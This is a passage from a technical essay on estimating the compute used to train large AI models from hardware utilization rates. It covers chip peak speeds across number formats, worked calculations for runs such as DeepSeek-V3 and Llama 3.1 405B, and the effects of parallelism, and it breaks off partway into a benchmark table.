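Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model on 256 H100s that ran far below its expected speed. Someone had left a debugging setting on in the shared code, which made the GPUs check every data exchange over a much slower channel, so they spent most of their time waiting. Removing the setting raised utilization by a factor of 2.5. A company about to spend months on a training run would probably find such a fault in its first tests.

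Such a company also has a financial reason to look for smaller faults. When Reflection replaced one routine in Beam's software that was slowing communication between chips, each training step became 10 percent shorter. A similar reduction for Llama 3.1 405B would have saved about 3 million GPU-hours. That is more than six million euros at two euros an hour, the price that EngGPT2's developers assumed for an older chip.

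A frontier run should therefore be expected to achieve higher utilization than the average research job, and Llama 3.1 405B did, with 35 to 37 percent for the whole run against 25 percent. But spending more does not guarantee high utilization. The research jobs on 5,888 GPUs cost a great deal per hour and averaged under 14 percent, and Beam, a company's main model, had about the same rate over its whole run.

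Outsiders also apply the defaults to the hundreds of systems from universities and small companies in databases of AI models. For those systems, the NVIDIA group is probably a better guide than Meta. It may even overstate the utilization they achieve, because few universities have access to engineers like NVIDIA's.

### Do the two estimation methods agree?

Another way to test the defaults is to compare a hardware-based estimate with an operation count for the same model. OpenAI published five such pairs in 2018, and the two figures differ by a factor of 1.4 at most. For AlexNet, the hardware method gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64e19 FLOP) and the count gave 0.0054. The gap was widest for neural architecture search, where the hardware method gave 31 petaflop/s-days and the count gave 22.

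In Epoch AI's 2022 comparison, the two methods' estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues also found similar estimates when they compared the methods on models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. They recommended that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method, use the other method as a check, and allow a margin of error, since both are approximations.

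A hardware-based estimate that uses a published MFU will match the operation count, apart from any stoppages, because the MFU is calculated from that count. The match therefore doesn't show whether 0.3 is a good guess for a developer who publishes no MFU.

Only comparisons that use an assumed utilization rate can test the default. If the default is 0.3, a gap of at most a factor of 1.7 in those comparisons means real utilization was between 18 and 51 percent. Beam's utilization was below that range, since applying 0.3 to its GPU-hours overestimates its compute by a factor of 2.3. The largest gap in Epoch AI's 2022 comparison is therefore no longer a safe upper limit on the error.

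### Which runs nobody can check

All these comparisons rely on developers disclosing the model's size, data and hours, and undisclosed runs may not resemble the documented ones.

Papers on training software favour fast systems, which is a reason to expect secret runs to be less efficient than the ones they describe. That reason is weaker when the comparison is with whole runs by developers who publish openly. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and Apertus came from a public research project. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have more experience with very large runs, so their rates could well be higher than those in the table. Llama 3.1 405B is the only run in the table from a company of similar size with a model of similar size.

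Even published figures can be too coarse for calculating utilization. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining from one release to the next, asks for compute and training time to one significant figure. That is enough for many purposes, but the rounding errors build up when one figure is divided by another. Llama 3.1 405B's GPU-hours amount to about 11 weeks on 16,384 GPUs. If Meta had reported 4e25 FLOP and 10 weeks, the back-calculated utilization would be 41 percent instead of 35 percent.

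The documented rates also come mainly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Beam's MFU fell to 14 percent in a later stage with sequences of 32,000 tokens, and to 8 percent with sequences of 512,000.

After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and learned from the outcomes. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more than twice the GPU-hours of pretraining, and at least four fifths of those GPUs were generating the model's attempts instead of training it. Reflection's table of MFU figures doesn't include this stage. Anyone estimating the compute used in reinforcement learning has to apply a utilization rate measured on quite different work, so the error could be large in either direction.

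### Is utilization rising?

Epoch AI estimated that utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.0 (no growth) to 1.2, based on only 22 models. Better software and more experience ought to produce such a rise, but it would explain only about 7 percent of the growth in the compute behind leading models, which is about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI left utilization out of its main analysis of that growth because both the sample and the trend were small.

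Small yearly increases in utilization add up. If 0.3 was right in 2022 and utilization rose by 10 percent a year, the right figure for 2026 would be 0.44. The interval around that trend gives a range of 0.30 to 0.62, which is as wide as the uncertainty the trend was supposed to reduce.

The runs disclosed in 2025 and 2026 do not fit an increase of that kind. Apertus achieved 21 to 32 percent, depending on the hours used in the calculation, EngGPT2 about 21 percent, and Beam 13 or 14 percent. These are only a handful of models, their developers were not in Epoch AI's earlier sample, and Beam's design tends to score low, so utilization may still be rising at the largest companies. A trend fitted to 22 models is likewise weak grounds for raising the default every year. An estimator who had raised it annually since 2022 would now assume 44 percent and overstate Beam's pretraining compute more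 than threefold.

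## How does the right value change with chip generation and number format?

Epoch AI's estimate that utilization rises 1.1-fold a year pools runs on several generations of chips, so it mixes two opposite effects. Chip makers tend to raise peak speed faster than memory and network speed, so a new chip often achieves a smaller share of its peak than its predecessor. Engineers then improve the software, sometimes for years, and the share rises again. The right value therefore depends on the chip and on how mature its software was when the run took place. It also depends on the number format, because the same training speed can be 40 percent of a chip's BF16 peak and 20 percent of its FP8 peak.

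### Peak speed against memory speed

The table lists peak speeds per GPU in TFLOP/s, without sparsity, for five NVIDIA chips. A dash means the chip has no faster mode for that format.

| Chip | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit FLOP per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 (FP16 only) | – | – | 0.9 TB/s | 139 |
| A100 | 312 | – | – | 2 TB/s | 156 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,978 | – | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
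| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8 TB/s | 313 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8 TB/s | 313 |

The memory figures for the V100 and A100 come from *H100 white paper*, a set of notes on NVIDIA's document of that name. The H100 and GB200 figures come from the cloud provider DataCrunch, and the GB300 figures come from *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a page by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

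These peaks are easy to get wrong when taken from a data sheet. NVIDIA advertises 10,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 for the GB200 superchip, but that module holds two GPUs and the figure assumes sparsity, so the peak for one GPU without sparsity is a quarter of that, or 2,500 TFLOP/s. For a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs, NVIDIA lists 1,440,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity and 1,080,000 without. Halving the larger number to remove sparsity would give 10,000 TFLOP/s per GPU instead of the correct 15,000.

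The name of the generation isn't enough to know a chip's peak either. SemiAnalysis gives 16-bit peaks of 1,750, 2,250 and 2,500 TFLOP/s for three versions of Blackwell, the GPU in the GB200. The versions run at different power levels and clock speeds. Reflection used 2,250 for Beam's GB300 chips, so combining its 21 percent MFU with the 2,500 in the table would overstate the compute by 11 percent.

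The last column of the table is the number of 16-bit operations a chip must perform per byte read from memory to run at peak speed. The higher this number, the more easily the arithmetic circuits end up idle, waiting for data. Between the V100 and the GB200, peak speed rose 20-fold and memory bandwidth about ninefold. Most of that gap opened with the H100, which has 3.2 times the A100's peak speed but only 1.7 times its bandwidth. From the H100 to the GB200, speed and bandwidth rose almost equally, so the number doesn't always rise much with a new generation.

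Meta's step-level MFU fell from 49 percent for the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on A100s to at best 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. The newer model was six times larger and ran on at least four times as many chips, so the change of chip may explain only part of the drop.

Power also limits utilization. The H100's peak assumes a clock speed of 1,830 MHz. When Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy with one large BF16 matrix multiplication, its clock averaged 1,352 MHz because the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that speed it cannot exceed 74 percent of its peak, even with no delays from memory or the network. They also ran FP16 multiplications on a GB200 for 50 minutes, and its counters showed a utilization of about 55 percent. Real training also includes many slower operations.

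Utilization can drop when training moves to a new chip, as it did in the GB200's first results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies compete to train standard models as fast as possible. In June 2025, NVIDIA reported that 512 GB200 GPUs trained the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark 2.2 times as fast as 512 GPUs of the H100's generation. Peak speed had risen 2.5-fold, so utilization had dropped by about an eighth. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs became 2.5 times as fast, about the same as the rise in peak speed. The whole model now fitted into one GPU's memory, which removed much of the communication between chips.

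The gap closed as the software improved. In NVIDIA's *Performance*, an archive of benchmark results by software release, the H100 and GB200 both reach about 40 percent of their FP8 peaks on Llama 3.1 405B in release 26.02. The H100 run used 1,024 GPUs and the GB200 run used 256.

### How much software adds on the same chip

The clearest record of software gains is for the H100. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, gives results for training GPT-3 175B on the same 128 H100s with successive versions of NVIDIA's software. The tests used NVIDIA's benchmarking scripts on an NVIDIA-owned cluster. Between January and December 2024, MFU rose from 34 to 54 percent of the BF16 peak in BF16, and from 29.5 to 39.5 percent of the FP8 peak in FP8. Training speed rose by more than half in BF16 and by a third in FP8.

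Patel and Nishball attribute the gains to NVIDIA engineers who rewrote the matrix multiplication programs and freed parts of the chip that had been busy with communication. Larger models also benefited. With the later software, Llama 3.1 405B reached about 54 percent utilization in BF16 on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s, while Meta had reported 41 percent for its actual training run on 16,384. Some of that difference comes from Meta's larger cluster and from the benchmark lasting minutes instead of months.

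Speed gains shrink as a chip ages. Llama 3 8B ran only slightly faster on the H100 in April 2025 than in November 2024. In NVIDIA's archive, the speed of Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s rose about 1 percent, from 727 TFLOP/s per GPU in release 25.09 to 736 in release 26.02.01.

An estimator therefore needs to know when a run took place and which chip it used. A default of 0.35 would have been about right for GPT-3 on H100s in January 2024 and a third too low by December. The first large runs on a new chip probably call for a lower figure than later ones. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on GB200 racks, which had immature software and links that kept failing. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, was still in early testing in July 2026. Its first training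 runs may have similar problems.

### One speed, several utilization rates

Suppose a GB200 trains a model at 1,000 TFLOP/s. That is 40 percent of its BF16 peak, 20 percent of its FP8 peak and 10 percent of its FP4 peak. Each rate gives the correct throughput only when multiplied by the peak for the same format. Multiplying the 40 percent rate by the FP8 peak gives 2,000 TFLOP/s, and multiplying it by the FP4 peak gives 4,000.

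This mistake is easy to make because not everyone uses the same denominator. Meta, DeepSeek and Reflection calculate MFU against the BF16 peak, although DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in FP8. Patel and Nishball use the peak of whichever format the test ran in, so their FP8 percentages are lower than their BF16 ones even though FP8 training was faster. By December 2024, GPT-3 training ran at about 781 TFLOP/s per GPU in FP8 and 534 in BF16.

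Switching to a smaller number format raises a chip's actual speed by less than its peak speed. Pedersen and colleagues timed large matrix multiplications on a GB200 in several formats. FP8 was 1.8 times as fast as BF16, with a peak twice as high, and NVIDIA's four-bit format, NVFP4, was 3.4 times as fast, with a peak four times as high. Numbers with so few bits cover a narrow range, so the chip has to store a scaling factor for each small block of them and apply it during the calculation, which accounts for part of the shortfall.

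Switching to a smaller number format speeds up a whole training run less than it does individual multiplications, because it does little to shorten the time spent on other work. Moving from BF16 to FP8 on the H100 sped up GPT-3 training by a factor of 1.46. For DeepSeek-V3 in release 25.11 of NVIDIA's software, the factor was 1.28 on the GB200 and 1.13 on the GB300. The peak doubled in each case, so utilization measured against the peak of the format in use fell by between a quarter and almost a half.

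### DeepSeek-V3, calculated both ways

DeepSeek-V3 is a 2024 mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it shows how much the choice of denominator matters for a real run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours. The chips were 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. Its BF16 and FP8 peaks are the same as the H100's. Using six operations per active parameter per token:

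- 6 × 37e9 parameters × 14.8e12 tokens = 3.29e24 FLOP
- 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds = 9.59e9 chip-seconds
- 3.29e24 FLOP ÷ 9.59e9 chip-seconds = 343 TFLOP/s per GPU
- 343 ÷ 989 = 35 percent of the BF16 peak
- 343 ÷ 1,978 = 17 percent of the FP8 peak

DeepSeek itself later reported an MFU of 38.9 or 43.7 percent against the BF16 peak, depending on how attention is counted (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The lower figure counts only half of the attention matrix, which is all that is needed because each token attends only to the tokens before it. The higher figure counts the whole matrix, as Megatron-LM does. Against the FP8 peak, the same speeds would be 19.5 and 21.8 percent.

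The difference between 35 and 38.9 percent utilization comes from the operation count. Zhao and colleagues count about 250e9 FLOP per token, while six times the active parameters gives 222e9 and leaves out attention. With 250e9, the total rises to 3.7e24 FLOP and the speed to 386 TFLOP/s, close to the 385 they measured.

The match is suspiciously close for a run that lasted almost two months. DeepSeek's report also gives a training rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek seems to have calculated the total from the steady training speed instead of reading it from a log. If so, the total leaves out stoppages, and the 39 percent is a step-level rate, not the utilization over the whole run.

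Someone who knew only the chip and the GPU-hours would have gotten a good estimate, 3.3e24 FLOP, by applying a default utilization of 0.35 to the BF16 peak. If they had also learned that DeepSeek trained in FP8 and reasonably used the FP8 peak instead, the same default would have given 6.6e24 FLOP, about double what the model required.

### NVIDIA's record on the GB300

NVIDIA uses DeepSeek-V3 as a benchmark for its newer chips. In 2026, it announced a record of 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU on 256 GB300s, up from 606 in earlier GB200 results, and called this roughly a threefold gain in one generation. The percentages below divide each result by the 16-bit peak and by the FP8 peak. MXFP8, an FP8 format that scales numbers in small blocks, has the same peak as FP8.

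| Chip | Software release | Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | earlier results | not stated | 606 | 24% | 12% |
| GB200 | 25.11 | BF16 | 782 | 31% | 16% |
| GB200 | 25.11 | MXFP8 | 1,003 | 40% | 20% |
| GB200 | 26.08 | MXFP8 | 1,276 | 51% | 26% |
| GB300 | 25.11 | BF16 | 961 | 38% | 19% |
| GB300 | 25.11 | MXFP8 | 1,088 | 44% | 22% |
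| GB300 | 26.06 | MXFP8 | 1,648 | 66% | 33% |

NVIDIA ran the benchmark in MXFP8, so the record's 33 percent of FP8 peak, which looks ordinary, better describes how busy the chips were than its 66 percent of BF16 peak, which looks unusually high next to any default.

Most of the threefold gain came from software. For release 26.08, NVIDIA's *Performance* page lists 1,276 TFLOP/s for the GB200 and 1,635 for the GB300, which makes the newer chip 1.3 times as fast. The GB200 is 2.1 times as fast as in the earlier results. The two chips have the same BF16 and FP8 peaks, so the GB300's lead comes entirely from higher utilization. NVIDIA attributes this to the GB300's larger power budget and its larger memory, which lets engineers divide the model among fewer chips.

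NVIDIA also reported that software changes alone raised the GB300's throughput from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months. One of the changes moved the attention calculations from a 16-bit format to MXFP8. A software update can therefore change the mix of formats used in a run, and so the peak an estimator should use for the same chip.

These figures are close to a ceiling. The vendor tuned its own chips for a short test on 256 GPUs, and its mixture-of-experts benchmarks force an even spread of tokens among the experts, which keeps chips from waiting for others that have more tokens to process. A developer training a real model can only encourage an even spread. Beam, a model of the same general type, ran at about 470 TFLOP/s per GPU on 6,144 GB300s, less than a third of the record.

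Utilization also depends on the training software. NVIDIA reached 1,025 TFLOP/s on the same benchmark with the JAX framework after a nearly tenfold improvement in six months, so it must have started at around 100 TFLOP/s, or 4 percent of the BF16 peak. Outsiders who know that a company used GB300s seldom know which framework or version it used.

Utilization against the BF16 peak stops making sense with four-bit formats. NVIDIA's archive lists Llama 3.1 405B running at 3,428 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB300s in NVFP4, which is 137 percent of the BF16 peak and 23 percent of the FP4 peak. Readers can tell from a rate above 100 percent that something is wrong with the denominator, but they could miss the problem at 66 percent.

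### A run that changed format partway

A large run at NVIDIA shows how utilization changes when only the number format changes. Pedersen and colleagues followed 711 hours of pretraining on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The model was a mixture of experts that combined attention with Mamba layers, which relate tokens to one another with less compute than attention. It normally trained in a mixture of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, but the engineers switched everything to BF16 during several periods of debugging.

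Speed in TFLOP/s per GPU stayed about the same, but the reported MFU rose because pure BF16 has a lower peak than the mixture. The GPUs' own activity counters, which don't depend on any assumption about format, also rose and were within one percentage point of MFU on average in both modes.

Something other than arithmetic was probably limiting the speed, since arithmetic in BF16 takes longer. Pedersen and colleagues do not say what it was. The engineers may also have changed other settings while debugging, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but NVIDIA's benchmarks show much the same thing for a similar model. In release 26.08, Nemotron 3 Super runs at 831 TFLOP/s per GB300 in MXFP8 and 864 in NVFP4, a gain of 4 percent, although NVFP4 has three times the peak throughput.

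A run that mixes formats has no single peak on the data sheet. Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective one as a harmonic mean, weighted by the number of operations in each format:

P_eff = (F₁ + F₂ + …) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

Each F is the number of operations the run performs in one format, and each P is the chip's peak speed in that format. The formula divides the total number of operations by the time the chip would need to do them all at peak speed.

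Slower formats lower the effective peak by more than their share of the work suggests. If a GB200 does 90 percent of its operations in NVFP4 and 10 percent in BF16, the effective peak is 1 ÷ (0.9/10,000 + 0.1/2,500), or about 7,700 TFLOP/s. An ordinary weighted average would give 9,250, which is too high because the BF16 operations take up almost a third of the time.

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula nearly settles which peak is right. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that most matrix multiplications ran in FP8, while attention, the output layer and a few smaller parts stayed in BF16 or FP32. If we roughly count the 222e9 FLOP per token from the active parameters as FP8 and the remaining 28e9 as BF16, the effective peak is about 1,780 TFLOP/s. The chips' 385 TFLOP/s was therefore about 22 percent of what they could have done. The 39 percent figure is a convention that makes the run easier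 to compare with others.

Outsiders can rarely use the formula because developers seldom publish the share of operations in each format. The formula is still useful for checking a published rate that seems too high or too low.

### When the format is unknown

MedBERT, the model that a team trained on one V100 for a week without stating the format, shows how large the resulting error can be. *H100 white paper* lists 5,120 general-purpose cores for the V100 at 1.53 GHz. With two operations per core per cycle, that is 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32, and FP16 doubles it to about 31. The tensor cores reach 125 TFLOP/s in FP16. With a utilization of 0.3, a week of training comes to:

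| Assumption about the run | Peak speed | Estimate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, no tensor cores | 15.7 TFLOP/s | 2.8e18 FLOP |
| FP16, no tensor cores | 31 TFLOP/s | 5.7e18 FLOP |
| FP16 with tensor cores | 125 TFLOP/s | 2.3e19 FLOP |

The factor of four that Epoch AI gives for MedBERT matches the gap between FP16 with and without tensor cores. The table's full eightfold range exaggerates the uncertainty, because general-purpose cores tend to get closer to their much lower peak. Most of the networks that Hobbhahn ran on a P100, a chip without tensor cores, reached 30 to 75 percent of peak. Pairing the lower peak with a higher utilization rate therefore brings the estimates closer together than using 0.3 for every peak.

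When a model's number format is missing, Epoch AI staff generally assume FP32 if the model is from before 2019. They also use a language model to sort models by format, and it made errors on 4 percent of 192 test cases. Once the number of operations has been estimated, the database gives every FLOP the same weight, whether it is in FP8 or FP32.

The newest chips have the same problem as the V100. A GB300's peak is 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 15,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, six times as high, and a company that announces how many GB300s it used may well not say which formats it trained in.

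There is less evidence for chips from makers other than NVIDIA. For Google's TPUs, Pedersen and colleagues cite a 2023 Google benchmark of the TPU v4, which Google used to train PaLM at 46 percent MFU. Applying a utilization rate from NVIDIA's chips to a newer TPU means guessing about both the hardware and the number format.

A default utilization is therefore valid only when multiplied by the peak performance for the number format it was calibrated on. The 30 to 40 percent default for large language models comes mostly from runs whose developers measured utilization against a 16-bit peak, including GPT-3, the Megatron-LM tests and Llama 3.1 405B. An estimator who uses it should multiply by the 16-bit peak, even for a run in FP8.

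Using the BF16 peak will somewhat underestimate the compute of a well-tuned FP8 run. In the three comparisons above, FP8 training was 1.13 to 1.46 times as fast as BF16 training, so a rate that was right for BF16 would give an estimate 12 to 32 percent too low. Multiplying the same rate by the FP8 peak would give an estimate 37 to 77 percent too high. An estimate based on the FP8 peak needs a lower rate, such as the 17 to 20 percent that DeepSeek-V3 achieved.

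## How does it change with model size, architecture and parallelism?

Utilization varies widely even on the same chip with the same software and number format, because it depends on how much arithmetic each chip can do before it has to wait. Model size, architecture and parallelism (how engineers divide the work among chips) all affect this.

### What happens in one training step

In each training step, the chips process one batch of text and then update the parameters once. A chip spends the step running kernels (mostly matrix multiplications), waiting for data from other chips, or waiting for something else, such as a slower chip that has not finished its share. Step-level utilization is then roughly:

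U = K × T_compute ÷ (T_compute + T_communication + T_waiting)

K is kernel efficiency, the share of peak speed that the chip reaches while its kernels run. T_communication includes only exchanges that hold up the arithmetic. Chips can send data in the background while they calculate, which adds no time as long as the calculation takes longer than the transfer. Recomputation lowers K because it lengthens T_compute without adding to the operations that the model requires. With full recomputation, a chip does four operations for every three required, so K can't exceed 75 percent.

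The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) has enough detail for an example. In one phase of training this 340-billion-parameter dense model, NVIDIA used 1,536 H100s. Each step took 10.3 seconds, and MFU was 42.4 percent of the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s. The time breaks down as follows, if we assume a kernel efficiency of 0.65:

- 0.424 × 989e12 FLOP/s × 10.3 s = 4.32e15 FLOP of required work per GPU
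- 4.32e15 ÷ 989e12 = 4.4 seconds, if the GPU had run at its peak speed
- 4.4 ÷ 0.65 = 6.7 seconds of computing
- 10.3 − 6.7 = 3.6 seconds of communication and waiting
- 0.65 × 6.7 ÷ 10.3 = 0.42

The 0.65 is a guess, a little below the 74 percent that an H100's clock speed allows under heavy load. If it is right, halving the 3.6 seconds of waiting would raise utilization to 51 percent. Chips with twice the peak speed and the same network would compute for 3.4 seconds instead of 6.7 but still wait for 3.6. Utilization would fall to about 31 percent, and training would be only 1.5 times as fast.

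Waiting is the hardest part to predict, because the chips work in step and each must wait for the slowest. *MegaScale* describes machines at ByteDance that took about 10 percent longer than the others to do the same calculations. Removing them raised MFU by about 0.7 percent. In another job, MFU declined gradually during training, although the calculations took no longer. Small irregular delays, some from the software clearing out unused memory, were making some GPUs late for the exchange at the end of each step, and the gaps grew over time. The decline stopped after ByteDance's engineers changed or removed the code responsible.

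### Three ways to divide a model

In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the copies exchange their gradients, the adjustments each one calculated for the parameters, so that they all make the same update. Narayanan and colleagues note that with a common method, the time this exchange takes is proportional to 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 1,000 lengthens it by only about 10 percent. But the exchange takes about as long for a small batch as for a large one, so data parallelism becomes inefficient when each copy has little text to process.

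A model that doesn't fit on one GPU can still use data parallelism if each GPU stores a fraction of the parameters and fetches the rest as it needs them. Narayanan and colleagues tested one such method, ZeRO-3, on a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences. Throughput per GPU was 144 TFLOP/s on 384 A100s, 88 on 768 and 44 on 1,536, so training would have taken 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 GPUs.

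Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer among GPUs, which must combine their partial results before the next calculation. In Megatron-LM, this takes two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If t GPUs share a layer, each GPU communicates 8 × (t − 1)/t times the size of the layer's output, or seven times the output size with eight GPUs. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism within a group of GPUs with very fast links, usually a single server. The split also leaves each GPU with smaller matrices, which it may process less efficiently.

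The original *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports that a single V100 GPU ran at 39 TFLOP/s, or 30 percent of its peak. With an 8.3-billion-parameter model spread over 512 GPUs, each GPU ran at 76 percent of that speed, or 23 percent of peak. Most of the shortfall from peak would have remained even with no communication between GPUs.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of layers, called a stage, and each stage passes its results to the next. Neighboring stages exchange only the data at their shared boundary, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, so there is far less traffic than in tensor parallelism. However, some GPUs sit idle during each step. The last stage has to wait at the start for the first results to reach it, and the first stage finishes its forward passes early and then waits for the backward passes to return.

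Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. To shrink it, they cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. For p stages and m microbatches:

bubble ÷ ideal computing time = (p − 1) ÷ m

With eight pipeline stages and eight microbatches, each GPU is idle for 7/8 as long as it computes, or 47 percent of the step. With 64 microbatches, it is idle for about 10 percent.

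Narayanan and colleagues trained the same 175-billion-parameter model with their own combination of methods, dividing each copy among 96 GPUs. If eight of those GPUs shared each layer, as was usual for their large models, there were 12 stages. The 384-GPU run held four copies of the model, each receiving 384 microbatches of one sequence, so the bubble was 11/384, or 3 percent. The 1,536-GPU run held 16 copies with 96 microbatches each, so the bubble was 11/96, or 11 percent. The formula predicts an 8 percent drop in speed per GPU, which matches the measured drop from 153 to 141 TFLOP/s.

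The match may be partly luck. The same team had developed a schedule that gives each GPU several smaller, separate sets of layers instead of one. Using v sets divides the bubble by v but multiplies the traffic between stages by v. If they used it in this test, the bubble was smaller than the simple formula predicts, and communication caused more of the loss.

The formula also assumes that every stage takes equally long. DeepSeek-V3 has three dense layers at the front and extra work at the end, so stages with the same number of layers don't necessarily have the same amount of work. When NVIDIA evened out the stages for its 2026 benchmark runs, overall performance improved by 4 percent.

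MegaScale measured the effect of communication on MFU in each of these methods. The baseline was Megatron-LM, which reached 47.7 percent MFU when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 A100s. After changes to the model itself, overlapping more of the communication with computation added 2.2 percentage points for tensor parallelism, 2.5 for pipeline parallelism and 1.5 for data parallelism. Other changes, including a larger batch, helped bring MFU to 65.3 percent, so no single method of dividing the model accounted for most of the increase.

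### Combining them: the Megatron-LM results

Large training runs usually combine the methods. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server, adding pipeline stages across servers until the model fits in memory, and using data parallelism for any GPUs left over. They tested this on ten models, giving larger models more GPUs. The table shows five of them. The last column counts recomputation, so MFU is about a quarter lower than the figures shown.

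| Parameters | A100s | GPUs per copy (tensor × pipeline) | Copies | Sequences per GPU per step | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 32 | 1 × 1 | 32 | 16 | 44% |
| 18.4 billion | 256 | 8 × 1 | 32 | 4 | 43% |
| 145.6 billion | 1,536 | 8 × 8 | 24 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 529.6 billion | 2,520 | 8 × 35 | 9 | 1 | 52% |
| 1,008 billion | 3,072 | 8 × 64 | 6 | 1 | 52% |

Utilization rose as the model and the cluster grew, although the largest model needed 512 GPUs for each copy and the smallest needed only one. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to larger matrices, which GPUs process more efficiently, and to communication that grew no faster than the computing. The model became almost 600 times larger while the number of GPUs rose 96-fold, and each GPU had about 37 times as much arithmetic per step. In the step-time formula, T_compute grew enough to keep the other terms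 small by comparison.

### Do larger models deserve a lower default?

Epoch AI's 2022 guide recommended assuming a utilization of 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks, because a large model has to move more data through memory and the network. But utilization rises with model size in the Megatron-LM results and among the three Llama 3.1 models, where the 405-billion-parameter model had a much higher rate over its whole training run than the 8-billion-parameter model. When nobody tunes the software, larger models do get lower utilization, as the guide reasoned.

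The cloud provider Lambda measured this in late 2025. Lowman, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques to boost your training efficiency*, trained the Llama 3.1 models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with TorchTitan, an open-source training program. They compared its default settings with their own, using sequences of 8,192 tokens and BF16:

| Model | GPUs | MFU, default settings | MFU, tuned |
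|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 44% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 24% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 | 29% | 53% |

With default settings, the two larger models ran much less efficiently than the smallest, but after tuning all three were within about five percentage points of MFU of each other. The default settings for the 70-billion-parameter model dated from the A100 and used eight-way tensor parallelism and full recomputation to save memory. The newer chips had enough memory to do without either, and Lowman and colleagues roughly doubled MFU mainly by turning tensor parallelism off and recomputing less.

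Lambda rents out GPUs, so it had a reason to show a big improvement, and short tests on at most 128 GPUs are weak evidence about a months-long run on thousands. The size of the gap between default and tuned settings is still informative. Large models leave more room for error, so the team's skill matters more than it does for small ones. When the developer is unknown, this is a reason to use a wider range of plausible utilization rates for large models, and perhaps a lower bottom end.

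Memory partly explains this interaction between chips and settings. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) used a mathematical model to project that NVIDIA's H200 would train GPT-3 175B about three times as fast as the H100, because its larger memory allows bigger batches. The two chips have the same peak speed, so utilization would also have to roughly triple. The projection looks optimistic, but more memory does let engineers split the model less and give each GPU more work per step.

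Longer sequences can raise or lower utilization. When Lowman and colleagues lengthened the sequences from 8,192 tokens to 16,384 and 32,768, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model's MFU rose from 55 percent to nearly 60. Longer sequences add attention arithmetic, which counts as required work and keeps the circuits busy. At some length, though, the intermediate results no longer fit in memory, and engineers have to recompute them or divide the sequence among GPUs, which adds communication. That may be why MFU fell for Llama 3.1 405B at 131,072 tokens.

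#### The same model on more chips

A fixed model spread over more chips does lose efficiency, unless the batch grows with the cluster. MegaScale's engineers tested this on their 175-billion-parameter model with up to 12,288 A100s:

| A100s | Sequences per batch | MFU, MegaScale | MFU, Megatron-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 768 | 65.3% | 53.0% |
| 1,024 | 768 | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 59.1% | 48.7% |
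| 12,288 | 6,144 | 55.2% | 41.2% |

With the batch held at 768 sequences, quadrupling the GPUs lowered utilization by about 6 points for MegaScale and 8 for Megatron-LM. Utilization also fell as GPUs were added with batches of 6,144, but by less. Between the two middle rows, the number of GPUs tripled, but utilization did not fall, and Megatron-LM's rose by 4 points, because the batch was eight times as large. An estimator can therefore infer little about utilization from a cluster's size without knowing how much work each chip was given.

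Engineers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely to keep the chips busy, because beyond some size the model learns less from each token. They sometimes enlarge it partway through a run. Arcee, an American startup, raised the batch size from 12,288 to 16,384 sequences after 4.9 trillion tokens to speed up training of its 2026 model Trinity Large.

The MLPerf benchmark shows a more extreme case. In 2026, the cloud provider CoreWeave trained the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on three sizes of GB300 cluster:

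| GB300s | Time | Speed-up over 2,048 | Speed per GPU, relative to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
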